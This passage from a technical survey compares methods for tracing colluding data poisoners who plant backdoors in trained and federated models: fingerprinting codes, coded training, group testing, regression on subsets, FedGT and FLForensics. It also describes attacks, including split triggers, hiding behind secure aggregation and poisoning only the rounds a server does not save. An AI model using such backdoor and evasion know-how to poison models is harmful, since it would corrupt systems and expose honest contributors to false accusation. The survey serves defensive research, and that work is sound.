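- It also recovers the true label if no two patterns are exact opposites. Otherwise, the same outputs could come from one coalition with one label as the truth or from another coalition with the other label as the truth.
- It tracks the attackers if, in addition, all the patterns are different.

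Mathematicians call a table separable when all its patterns are different. Typical constructions need on the order of c² log n models, while the known lower bound is on the order of c log n. Qiao and colleagues build a tracking table by adding a separable table to one that recovers the label. Their example for eight contributors and two attackers uses 11 models.

The number of models needed to recover labels depends on the number of attackers, c, and on the share of the data each model must use, but not on the total number of contributors. If each model uses half the data, the construction needs 6 models for two attackers, 252 for five and 184,756 for ten.

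Real models also make ordinary mistakes, so Qiao and colleagues replaced exact matching with probabilities. They first measure how often each model mistakes one class for another on clean images. For each suspicious input, their decoder calculates how likely the observed outputs would be under every possible combination of coalition, true label and target label. A model trained on a coalition member's data should give the target label with probability S and otherwise behave as it does on clean images, while the other models should always behave as they do on clean images. The decoder then accuses the most probable coalition. In the experiments, S was 99% and the decoder considered coalitions of zero to three attackers.

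With 16 contributors, that means fewer than 700 possible coalitions. With 1,000 contributors and ten colluders, there are about 2.6 × 10²³, far too many to check.

### The tracking test

Qiao and colleagues tested tracking with 16 contributors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attacker put a 3 × 3 pixel trigger on 5% of their own images, and coalition members shared the same trigger. One table was designed for a single attacker, and every model in it used data from at least 11 contributors. The other was designed for two attackers, and its models could have as few as four contributors. The results are averages over ten runs:

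| Dataset | Actual attackers | One-attacker table: guilty / innocent accused | Two-attacker table: guilty / innocent accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.01 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 1.99 / 0.01 |
| MNIST | 3 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 2.68 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.83 / 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.18 / 0.82 | 1.72 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 2.36 / 0.36 |

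When used as intended, the two-attacker table identified nearly every attacker on MNIST and most of them on CIFAR-10. The one-attacker table failed badly when there were two attackers. Using it still led to one accusation on average, and the accused person was innocent 71% of the time on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for a name picked at random. This is much worse than with Tardos's code, where a coalition larger than planned may escape but innocent users are at no greater risk of false accusation.

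The CIFAR-10 errors would matter in practice. The method accused an average of 0.26 innocent people per attempt and never more than three people at once, so it must have accused someone innocent in at least 9% of attempts. The MNIST result for three attackers looks better than its average suggests, because the standard deviation of 0.94 is consistent with nine almost perfect runs and one with three false accusations.

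This early result comes from small networks under favourable conditions. All contributors had a similar mix of classes. Each attacker supplied a full dose of poison instead of a small share, so the independence assumption had a good chance of holding.

### When one poisoner is not enough

Fingerprinting codes do not need the independence assumption, because the marking assumption lets colluders choose either symbol wherever theirs differ. It has a natural counterpart in training, although what follows is an inference from the definitions and not a published theorem. Each contributor's column in the table is their codeword, and the list of models with the backdoor takes the place of the pirated copy. The marking assumption then becomes:

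- a model with no coalition members lacks the backdoor;
- a model with all the coalition members has the backdoor;
- a model with only some of them may or may not have it.

Suppose there are four contributors and six models, one for each pair, and contributors 1 and 2 are the coalition. (This is also the smallest table Qiao and colleagues found for recovering labels against two attackers with half the data in each model.) Here are three possible outcomes:

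| Contributors in the model | One attacker is enough | Both are needed | Some mixed models have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | backdoor | backdoor | backdoor |
| 1 and 3 | backdoor | clean | backdoor |
| 1 and 4 | backdoor | clean | clean |
| 2 and 3 | backdoor | clean | backdoor |
| 2 and 4 | backdoor | clean | clean |
| 3 and 4 | clean | clean | clean |

If one attacker is enough, only model 34 is clean, which clears contributors 3 and 4. The backdoor in model 13 must then come from contributor 1, and the backdoor in model 23 from contributor 2, so the owner finds the whole coalition.

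If both attackers are needed, only model 12 has the backdoor. An owner who believes one attacker is enough will clear contributors 1 and 3 because model 13 is clean, and contributors 2 and 4 because model 24 is clean, which leaves nobody to accuse. The probabilistic decoder would probably make the same mistake. With S at 99%, the true coalition would have had to fail in four models, a chance of one in 100 million, so an ordinary error in model 12's result would be a better explanation.

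The marking assumption still gives the right answer here. If two people colluded, the model trained on exactly those two people's data must have the backdoor. Only model 12 has it, so its two contributors are the colluders. A lone attacker would have put the backdoor in three models. However, the owner has to assume that the coalition has at most two members. No model was trained on data from three people, and every model was trained on data from at least one member of any group of three, so no results could rule out a coalition of three under the marking assumption.

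In the last column, models 12, 13 and 23 have the backdoor. The coalition could be contributors 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, since for each pair the model with both members has the backdoor and the model with neither is clean. Contributor 4 is innocent, but none of the other three can be accused with certainty. This is the majority word from Boneh and Shaw's proof applied to models, because a model has the backdoor exactly when it includes at least two of contributors 1, 2 and 3.

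### Group testing and the number of models

An owner who can safely assume that one attacker is enough to poison a model needs to train far fewer models. The same assumption underlies group testing, which Dorfman proposed in 1943 for finding syphilis among soldiers. A laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests them together, and a negative result clears everyone in the group. Laarhoven (2013) explains in *Efficient Probabilistic Group Testing Based on Traitor Tracing* that group testing is a special case of tracing colluders, in which the colluders release a 1 whenever at least one of them has a 1. Meerwald and Furon also worked on this connection.

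*Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* describes both problems with a list of probabilities θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_c, where θ_z is the probability that the output is 1 when z of the c colluders have a 1. The marking assumption sets θ₀ to 0 and θ_c to 1. Group testing also sets all the values in between to 1. Other values might describe a backdoor that needs several poisoners to work.

The next table uses the limits in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* to give the smallest number of models needed to find all ten colluders among 1,000 contributors if the owner scores each contributor separately. These numbers are only approximate for groups this small.

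| When a model with z of the c colluders has the backdoor | Limit | c = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever z is at least 1 (group testing) | 1.44 c log₂ n | 144 |
| When z is more than half of c | 2.18 c log₂ n | 217 |
| With probability 1/2, if z is neither 0 nor c | 5.77 c log₂ n | 575 |
| With probability z/c | 1.39 c² log₂ n | 1,382 |

In the first three rows, the number of models grows in proportion to c, as long as the owner knows how the backdoor responds to missing colluders. An owner who doesn't know has to plan for the last row, where the number of models grows with c².

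Practical codes need more models than these limits. The length formula for Tardos's code, which Škorić and Michiels also use, gives about 146 models for two colluders among 16 contributors with a 1% chance of any false accusation, and about 6,800 for ten colluders among 1,000 contributors with a 0.1% chance. These are estimates for large coalitions, and the constant proven for every coalition size raises them to about 700 and 33,000. Each model would use half the data on average, so training 146 models would take about as much computation as 73 ordinary training runs, and training 6,800 would take about as much as 3,400.

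By comparison, a table for 16 contributors that relies on the independence assumption has to distinguish 136 cases (16 lone attackers and 120 pairs). That takes at least eight models, because seven give only 128 different patterns.

Unlike film distributors, model owners who keep the training data can wait until somebody discovers the backdoor and then choose each new group of contributors based on earlier results. If one attacker can plant the backdoor alone, a search that repeatedly halves the list of suspects finds an attacker among 1,000 contributors with about ten models. Laarhoven warns that this kind of search doesn't work when the tests are noisy or when a positive result requires several defective items. If a backdoor needs both contributors 1 and 2, a split that separates them produces two clean models, which leaves no basis for choosing the next group.

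Waiting also means the attackers must submit their data before the owner draws the groups, so they can't adapt their poison to the code. They can still decide in advance how to divide the poison among themselves, which determines how many of them must be in a model's training group for the backdoor to appear.

Small groups make the loss of accuracy worse. Group testing is most efficient when about half the tests are negative, which with ten attackers means including only about 7% of the contributors in each model. Models trained on so little data may give the attacker's label by accident. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a fiftieth of the data, were wrong 44% of the time. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 5% of clean models would give any particular wrong label.

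Tardos's code has a related problem because it favours biases near 0 and 1. With 16 contributors and a code designed for two colluders, about one model in eight would include nobody and about one in eight would include everybody. A film distributor can tolerate a few scenes that are identical in every copy, but a model owner cannot train a model without data, and training one on everybody's data uses a full training run without helping to tell contributors apart.

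### Honest data inside the code

The most serious difficulty concerns innocent contributors, because Tardos's protection against false accusations requires the pirated copy to be independent of their codewords. This condition is reasonable when the owner hands out marked models. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) uses Tardos codes to trace leaked copies of a federated model and states the condition explicitly.

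In coded training, by contrast, an innocent contributor's codeword records which models include their data, and that data helps shape those models, so it can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker that makes a model mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. An honest contributor with many correctly labelled photographs of stop signs with stickers would teach the model to ignore the trigger. Another might happen to have photographs of speed-limit signs with yellow marks, which would strengthen the false association. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the geometry of the clean data is central to how vulnerable a model is to backdoors.

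Honest data could easily produce the last column of the six-model example. One poisoner's data may be enough to implant the backdoor when combined with contributor 3's data, which strengthens it, but not when combined with contributor 4's data, which dilutes it. Keeping the codewords secret does not help in this case, because the training process produces the majority word for the colluders.

It is possible to work out how this affects Tardos's scores. Let q₁ be the chance that a model has the backdoor when it includes a certain honest contributor, and q₀ the chance when it does not. At a position with bias p, the contributor's expected score is

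p · √((1−p)/p) · (2q₁ − 1) − (1−p) · √(p/(1−p)) · (2q₀ − 1) = 2(q₁ − q₀) · √(p(1−p)).

If the data has no effect on the backdoor, q₁ equals q₀ and the expected score is zero, as Tardos's proof requires. If the data raises the chance of the backdoor by a constant δ, averaging over the biases again cancels the square root and leaves 2δ/π for each model. Over m models, this honest contributor's expected total is 2δm/π, which reaches the threshold of 2m/(πc) when δ equals 1/c. In a code designed for ten colluders, an honest person whose data makes the backdoor ten percentage points more likely therefore has the same expected score as a typical colluder in the original setting.

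Smaller effects also make false accusations more likely. The code with 6,800 models limits the chance of accusing any particular innocent contributor to one in a million. But if that contributor's data makes the backdoor five percentage points more likely, the same estimate only limits the chance to about one in 30. Training more models doesn't solve the problem, because the unwanted score grows in proportion to m while random fluctuations grow only as √m.

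Nobody seems to have published a method that traces poisoners with a randomised fingerprinting code. Karim and colleagues exclude poisoned updates from their system, and *BlackCATT*, the other recent use of Tardos codes in federated learning, assumes there are none.

### Regression on random subsets

Some researchers have used similar tables of random groups without a fingerprinting code. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train models on random subsets and record how strongly each one predicts the attacker's label for a triggered input. They then fit a linear regression to estimate how much each source of data contributed to the prediction. A source can be a single example, a user or a website. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, also use regression on random subsets to predict a model's output.

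A regression normally needs more models than there are sources. Lin and colleagues use a version called LASSO, which sets most of the estimated effects to exactly zero. If only k of the n sources matter, LASSO needs on the order of k log n models. Group testing scales the same way, but LASSO doesn't require that a single poisoner be enough to plant the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues also found direct evidence that the amount of poison matters. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 of the 50,000 training images carried a trigger. Removing up to half of the images at random had no effect on the backdoor, so removing any single image from the full set would reveal almost nothing. The backdoor disappeared in very small subsets. The change happened somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data, or about 5 to 25 poisoned images. Because the owner doesn't know this range in advance, they vary the size of the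 subsets, much as Tardos varies the biases.

Lin and colleagues show that if the chance of including each source varies evenly between 0 and 1, a source's average effect is its Shapley value. This measure from game theory divides the result of a joint effort among the participants according to how much each adds on average. By the calculation in the previous subsection, a contributor's expected Tardos score per model is 2/π times the Shapley value of their data for the backdoor. Tardos's threshold therefore amounts to accusing anyone whose Shapley value is above 1/c.

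Shapley values add up to the whole effect, which here is 1 if a model trained on everyone's data has the backdoor and a model trained on no one's data doesn't. In film piracy, innocent users have a value of exactly zero, so the c colluders average 1/c each. In a trained model, honest contributors may have part of the total. If the backdoor appears whenever at least two of contributors 1, 2 and 3 are present, each has a value of one-third, and training more models cannot show that contributor 3 is innocent.

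In the experiments, the regression worked well against larger coalitions than Qiao and colleagues tried:

| Dataset | Sources | Poisoned sources | Share of accused sources that were poisoned | Share of poisoned sources found | Models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, grouped by user | 1,000 | 11 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 2,600 |
| ImageNet photographs, grouped by web address | 5,025 | 5 | 100% | 78.0% | 740 |

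The poisoned sources in each experiment shared a trigger, and in ImageNet they supplied only 100 poisoned images out of about 1.2 million. The method could also separate different attacks. When the same CIFAR-10 training set contained three triggers, each on 20 images, more than 96% of the images the method selected for an attack belonged to that attack.

Lin and colleagues saved computation in the two large experiments by starting with the full model and training it further on each subset, instead of training every model from scratch. The full model already has the backdoor, so further training on a subset without poison has to remove the backdoor. The results show that this can work, but the attackers in these tests didn't design their poison to survive further training.

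To limit false accusations, Lin and colleagues add a dummy column to the table for every source. They draw it the same way as the real column but ignore it when training the models. Any effect the regression finds for a dummy must be due to chance, so the dummies show how large an effect has to be before it is convincing. The investigator chooses a limit q, and the procedure guarantees that the number of false accusations, divided by the sum of the total number of accusations and 1/q, is at most q on average.

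This guarantee is very weak for small coalitions. A procedure that always accused only one person, who was innocent, would score 1/(1 + 1/q), which is less than q, so it would pass. The low error rates in the experiments are encouraging, but they don't establish a limit comparable to Tardos's on the chance of accusing an innocent person.

The guarantee also assumes that adding or removing an innocent source does not change the result when the rest of the subset is fixed. An honest contributor whose data strengthens the backdoor violates this assumption, and the effect found by the regression would be real. An investigator would have to examine the data itself to find out whether that contributor is a poisoner. False labels might reveal a poisoner, but some attackers use only correctly labelled examples.

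## Group tests and client scores in federated learning

A server in federated learning cannot examine a suspect's training examples, so FedGT and FLForensics trace attackers through the updates that clients send. FedGT adds up the updates in overlapping groups and tests the sums during training. FLForensics saves each client's updates and scores them after someone finds an input that the finished model gets wrong.

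### A trigger in pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, the best-known form of collusion between clients. The attackers divide a trigger among themselves. In the image experiments, the trigger consists of four small bars, and each of four clients adds only one bar to some of its images and gives those images the attacker's label. Although no client trains on the complete trigger, the shared model responds to it more strongly than to any single bar.

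Xie and colleagues tested the attack on loan records and three image collections. They compared it with an attack by a single attacker who used the complete trigger, keeping the total number of altered pixels nearly equal. In one MNIST test, the divided trigger still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

The attack also got past two defences that compare clients' updates. One replaces the average of the updates with a geometric median, which gives little weight to outliers. The four attackers' updates lay closer to the median than the single attacker's. The other defence, FoolsGold, reduces the weight of clients that repeatedly send similar updates. It gave each of the four attackers less weight than it gave the single attacker, but their combined weight could still be larger.

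Xie and colleagues compared four attackers with one, so the difference in their results could have come from dividing the trigger, adding attackers, or both. For several years, researchers credited the division of the trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, separated the two effects by adding a case in which four attackers all use the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When both kinds of attack had the same chance to tune their training, dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and whether it helped depended largely on where the pieces were. In a version of the original experiment, one attacker who attacked four times did almost as well as four attackers who attacked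 once each.

Lian and colleagues also checked whether the pieces of the trigger worked on their own, which matters more for tracing. They looked for models in which the complete trigger worked at least 80% of the time and every smaller combination of pieces worked at most 20% of the time. None of their 60 models with divided triggers met both conditions. In the median model, the best single piece was 86% as successful as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had all used the complete trigger. The attackers who divided the trigger had therefore planted several overlapping backdoors that could partly work alone.

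This is encouraging for group testing, which has the most trouble with backdoors that need several attackers at once. But the backdoor was much weaker with one attacker than with four, so a group with only one attacker may show little sign of it.

*Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) studies a later variant in which one attacker controls several clients and gives each a different trigger and a different false label. When the older method was used this way on traffic signs, each new backdoor weakened the ones already in the model, because the clients' updates pulled the parameters in different directions. The paper's own method reduces these conflicts, and all its backdoors worked more than 80% of the time. Qiao and colleagues define a coalition as attackers who share a trigger, so by their definition each of these backdoors has a coalition of one. That makes each backdoor easier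 to trace, but a misclassified input provides evidence only about the client behind that trigger.

### How secure aggregation hides attackers

A server that sees each client's update can sometimes work out what data the client holds. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

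Suppose three clients want to add up the numbers 5, 2 and 4. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 70, clients 1 and 3 on 20, and clients 2 and 3 on 50:

| Client | Own number | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 70 + 20 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 70 + 50 | −18 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 20 − 50 | −66 |

The numbers the clients send add up to 11, the correct total, but none of them reveals its client's original number. Real clients do the same for every model parameter.

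Secure aggregation also protects attackers. Most defences on the server look for unusual updates from individual clients, and Lian and colleagues point out that secure aggregation removes this evidence. In fingerprinting terms, every client has the same codeword, so even clear proof that the total contains poison doesn't help identify who supplied it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) had already argued that anomaly detection was unusable during federated training. It also found that an attacker with fewer than 1% of the clients could keep a backdoor in the model without making it less accurate.

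### FedGT: testing sums of updates

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise in which the server sees the sum of the updates from each of several overlapping groups of clients. This is group testing, as in coded training, but it requires far less computation because there is no need to train a separate model for each group. Each client trains once and submits the same update to every group it belongs to, so one round provides results for all the groups. In the main experiment, the testing round required about twice as much communication as an ordinary round of secure aggregation.

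They illustrate the idea with five clients and two groups:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If group A's sum contains poison and group B's doesn't, the clean result clears clients 2, 3 and 5, so the attacker is client 1, client 4 or both. If both sums contain poison, client 2 may have acted alone, or each group may contain a different attacker.

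For larger numbers of clients, Xhemrishi and colleagues take the table from an error-correcting code. These codes protect messages by checking overlapping sets of digits, so that the pattern of failed checks shows which digits are wrong. In FedGT, each client corresponds to a digit and each group to a check. The decoder has to work differently, because two wrong digits in the same check can cancel out, while two attackers in the same group generally don't. The table for 15 clients has eight groups of four.

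The server then tests the groups in four steps:

1. It measures the accuracy of each group's combined model on 100 labelled images of its own. If the attackers are targeting one class, it uses the accuracy on that class.
2. It summarises the weights in the last layer of each model as a single number, chosen to capture the largest differences between the groups.
3. It sorts the groups into clusters using these two measurements, because groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar values.
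4. It treats the cluster with the highest average accuracy as clean and all the other groups as poisoned. If there is only one cluster, every group counts as clean.

Some of these results will be wrong, so a clean result can't clear a client with certainty. The decoder assumes that each result has a 5% chance of being wrong and calculates how likely each client is to be an attacker. With 15 clients, there are 32,768 possible sets of attackers, but the decoder has to track at most 256 patterns for eight groups, because it goes through the clients one by one and records only which groups would contain an attacker so far. In the small example, client 2 belongs to both groups, so if client 2 is an attacker, the expected results are the same whichever other clients are attackers. The number of patterns doubles with every extra group, so tables with many groups need an approximate decoder.

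Xhemrishi and colleagues tried two ways to decide whom to accuse. Under the threshold rule, they accuse every client whose probability of guilt exceeds a threshold that gives equal weight to missed attackers and false accusations. Under the counting rule, they estimate the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and accuse that many of the most suspicious clients.

### Privacy and the size of the groups

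The server can add and subtract the groups' sums, which may reveal more than any one sum. If one group contained clients 1, 2 and 3 and another only clients 2 and 3, subtracting their sums would expose client 1's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients whose updates remain in any combination of the sums. In the 15-client table r is four, so the server can't isolate the updates of fewer than four clients.

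Larger groups give more privacy but make attackers harder to identify, because fewer groups are free of attackers and can be used to clear their members. If three of the 15 clients are attackers in random positions, a group of four has a 36% chance of containing none of them. For a group of eight, the chance is below 8%.

More attackers cause the same problem. On average, about six of the eight groups are clean with one attacker, about three with three attackers, and only about one with five. If every group contains an attacker and the tests are accurate, FedGT accuses all 15 clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues set the limit for this table at five attackers because, up to that number, randomly placed attackers have at most a 20% chance of contaminating every group.

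Their clustering test always treats the most accurate cluster as clean, so it can't show that every group contains poison. If every group had an attacker, the test would probably help exonerate the attackers in the least damaged groups.

Colluders may also be able to choose their positions. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest that the server could show clients the table for transparency. In the usual layout of this code, three well-placed attackers can contaminate all eight groups. The server could reduce this risk by assigning positions at random shortly before the test.

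### Results with 15 and 30 clients

In these experiments, the attackers used false labels without a trigger. On MNIST they labelled 1s as 7s, and on CIFAR-10 they labelled horses as deer. On ISIC2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, they labelled melanomas as harmless moles. The server ran the group test once, early in training. The next table gives the percentage of horses that the final CIFAR-10 model classified as deer, averaged over five runs with 15 clients:

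| Attackers | No defence | Geometric median | FedGT, counting rule | FedGT, threshold rule | Attackers known and excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 38.4 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The counting rule did badly with four or five attackers, because their number is hard to estimate when few groups are clean. The threshold rule kept the attack almost as weak as if the server had known who the attackers were, but it reduced the model's overall accuracy. With five attackers, accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without any defence and 80.5% when the server excluded exactly the five attackers. The most likely explanation is that the rule also excluded honest clients.

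For the threshold rule, Xhemrishi and colleagues report a score that combines missed attackers and false accusations, without separate figures for each. The score comes from a simulation in which 5% of group tests are wrong. By their definition of the score, the rule misjudged nobody when there was one attacker, about two of the 15 clients when there were three, and more than four when there were four or five. With four attackers, a server that accused nobody would make four mistakes, so FedGT was no better by this measure. Since the attack remained weak in the CIFAR-10 experiment, most of the threshold rule's mistakes were probably false accusations.

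The attack was weak on MNIST. Even with five attackers and no defence, the model classified only 3.2% of 1s as 7s.

The skin photographs came from several different imaging systems, so the clients' data differed much more. About 20% of the group tests gave the wrong result, compared with 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on MNIST. With five attackers and no defence, the model classified 38.7% of melanomas as moles. The threshold rule reduced this to 17.7%, lower than the 20.0% achieved by excluding only the real attackers. FedGT did better because it also excluded honest clients whose unusual data made the same mistake more common. In the one run without attackers, it reduced the share of misclassified melanomas from about 26% to 16%, presumably for the same reason. This might be useful to a hospital that only wants a better model, but anyone using FedGT to trace attackers would wrongly identify honest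 clients, even when there was no attack.

The largest experiment had 30 clients, six of them attackers, in 12 groups of six. The threshold rule again came close to the result for known attackers on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

FedGT would have more difficulty with a real backdoor, because the server's test images don't contain the trigger. The method works with any test on the groups' sums, so a server that had an image with the trigger could test with that instead, but somebody would first have to discover the backdoor.

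### FLForensics: scoring clients after an attack

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from an input the finished model misclassifies. During training, the method saves the shared model and every client's update at regular intervals, usually every tenth round. For CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and 150 saved rounds, this required about 15 GB of storage. When somebody reports such an input, the server uses the saved updates to calculate how much each client contributed to the error.

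Write ℓ(w) for the loss of a model with parameters w on the misclassified input, with the attacker's false label counted as the right answer. The loss is high when the model gives the false label a low probability, so planting the backdoor means reducing it. If training changes the parameters slightly, from w_t to w_{t+1}, the new loss is approximately

ℓ(w_{t+1}) ≈ ℓ(w_t) + ∇ℓ(w_t) · (w_{t+1} − w_t),

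where ∇ℓ(w_t) is the gradient of the loss. Adding this up over the rounds gives the total change in the loss. The change in the parameters comes from the clients' updates, so it is possible to estimate each client's share. If g_{i,t} is the update from client i in round t and α_t is the server's step size, the client's score is

s_i = −Σ_t α_t ∇ℓ(w_t) · g_{i,t},

with the sum taken over the saved rounds in which the client took part. A positive score means that the client's updates made the false label more likely. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues rescaled all the updates to the same length so that a few large ones would not dominate the scores.

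An honest client can also have a high score. If the false label is "speed-limit sign", an honest client with many photographs of speed-limit signs will make the model more likely to give that label to any image, including one with the trigger. Honest data causes the same problem in coded training, but FLForensics can handle this form of it. The server uses the same label to calculate a second score, s′, for an input without the trigger, such as random noise. The honest client has high scores on both inputs, while an attacker has a high score only on the input with the trigger.

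The server then uses both scores to decide whom to accuse:

1. It puts the two scores on the same scale and sorts the clients into clusters, using an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
2. It keeps the clusters whose average s is positive.
3. For each of these clusters, it divides the total of s′ by the total of s. It also calculates this ratio for all the remaining clusters together.
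4. It accuses every client in a cluster whose own ratio is no higher than the combined one.

Suppose one cluster contains 20 attackers, who average 4 for s and 0.4 for s′, and another contains 10 honest clients, who average 2 for s and 3 for s′. The ratio of s′ to s is 0.1 for the attackers, 1.5 for the honest clients, and 38/100, or 0.38, for the two clusters combined, so the server accuses only the attackers.

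Because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, at least one cluster's ratio must be at or below it. The procedure therefore always produces an accusation if any cluster has a positive average, even when the input is an ordinary mistake. Jia and colleagues suggest that the server first check whether s and s′ are within a factor of five of each other in every suspicious cluster and, if they are, treat the input as an ordinary mistake. In a test with 50 inputs of each kind, this check correctly classified 96% of the attackers' inputs and 98% of the ordinary mistakes. At that rate, investigating 1,000 ordinary mistakes would lead to about 20 rounds of false accusations.

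### What the theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that the scores put the clients in the right order. On the attacker's input, a malicious client scores at least as high as an honest client without an unusual number of examples of the false label. The difference s′ − s is also no larger for a malicious client than for any honest client. These results require all clients to take part in every saved round and the loss to change in a straight line for small changes in the parameters. They also depend on a formal definition of a poisoning attack. In every saved round, if the server applied only one client's update:

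- a malicious client's update would leave the loss on the attacker's input no higher than any honest client's update would;
- a malicious client's update would leave the loss on the ordinary input no lower than any honest client's update would.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which assumes the right order in each round, and the proof only adds up the rounds. An attack can fall outside the definition if a malicious client behaves honestly in one of the saved rounds, or if an honest client's data supports the false label more strongly than the weakest attacker's does. The theorem also doesn't show how far apart the two groups' scores will be, so the clustering could still fail to separate them. Unlike Tardos's guarantee, it puts no limit on the chance of a false accusation.

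### Tests against fixed and adaptive attacks

The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem. Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image collections and a set of tweets, usually with 20 attackers among 100 clients. They used three attacks on each dataset. Two of the attacks used a trigger, and the third, called the edge attack, used unusual inputs that needed no trigger, such as unripe bananas with the label "cucumber". In 11 of the 15 tests, FLForensics identified all the attackers and accused nobody else. It made a few errors in the other four:

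| Test | Attackers missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, edge attack | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Tweets, one of the trigger attacks | 0 of 20 | 2 of 80 |
| Tweets, edge attack | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 |
| Photographs of fruit, edge attack | 1 of 8 | 1 of 32 |

The score for the ordinary input made a large difference. Without it, the method accused eight to ten honest clients in ten of the 12 tests with 100 clients. Poison Forensics, the earlier method for individual examples, accused ten honest clients in each of the CIFAR-10 trigger tests, even though Jia and colleagues let it use the clients' private data.

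In the CIFAR-10 edge test, retraining without the accused clients reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, even though two attackers were missed and still took part.

FLForensics can also detect some attacks in which every label is correct, since it examines updates and doesn't depend on false labels. In one test, the attackers altered photographs of cats so that the model processed them much like photographs of dogs, but kept the label "cat". FLForensics flagged all the attackers, but it also wrongly flagged five of the 80 honest clients.

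Jia and colleagues then tried attackers who behave honestly some of the time or use triggers that are harder to learn. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Attackers' strategy | Attack success | Attackers missed (of 20) | Honest clients accused (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Attack in each round with probability 50% | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Attack in each round with probability 20% | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
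| Attack in every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| Put the trigger in random places | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Use a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers can avoid FLForensics only by making their attack less effective. This is broadly true of the strategies they tried, though two attackers escaped in an attack that still worked more than half the time. The last row is worrying because FLForensics accused ten honest clients and none of the attackers in an attack that had practically no effect.

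The tests did not include attackers who know which rounds the server saves and behave honestly only in those rounds. If the server saves every tenth round, such attackers could poison the other nine, and the saved updates would contain no direct evidence against them. The server could make this harder by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

### What each method must observe

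The two methods need different information, so a server may be able to use only one of them:

| | FedGT | FLForensics |
|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | Sums of updates from groups of clients | Every client's own updates |
| Evidence of an attack | Lower accuracy on the server's test images | An input that the finished model misclassifies |
| When it works | During training | After training, from saved rounds |
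| Attacks in the experiments | False labels without a trigger | Triggers, unusual inputs and altered images with correct labels |
| Largest number of clients tested | 30 | 100 |

FLForensics can't be used with secure aggregation, because the server would have only the total of the updates. Its archive is also a privacy risk, since anyone who broke into the server after training could obtain every saved update. FedGT keeps part of secure aggregation's protection, but its current test depends on damage that a well-made backdoor doesn't cause.

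A server may be able to combine group tests with client scores. The formula for a client's score, s_i, multiplies the gradient by the client's update, so the score of a group's sum is the sum of its members' scores. The server could save the groups' sums during training, wait until somebody found a triggered input, and then calculate a score for each group without seeing any individual update. FedGT's decoder could use these scores in place of the accuracy test. However, the server couldn't rescale individual updates, and a group might score highly because of an honest member. Neither Xhemrishi and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tried this.

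Jia and colleagues did not test divided triggers either. They gave all the malicious clients the same trigger, so each had trained on the pattern in the misclassified input. A client that had trained on only one bar might score lower for the complete trigger than some honest clients, which would violate the definition that the theorem relies on. But Lian and colleagues found that single pieces of a trigger often work on their own. An investigator who knew the complete trigger could therefore test inputs with one bar at a time, and the scores for each bar might help identify the client that had trained on it.

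## Removal tests and gradient scores for data owners

An investigator who has the training data, or a good record of it, can look for poisoners without a code or special groups of contributors. The investigator can remove the influence of part of the data from the finished model and see whether the backdoor still works, or compare each training example's gradient with that of the misclassified input. Like FLForensics, both methods start after someone has reported a misclassified input. The two methods differ most when several contributors hold the same poison.

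### Removing clusters of examples

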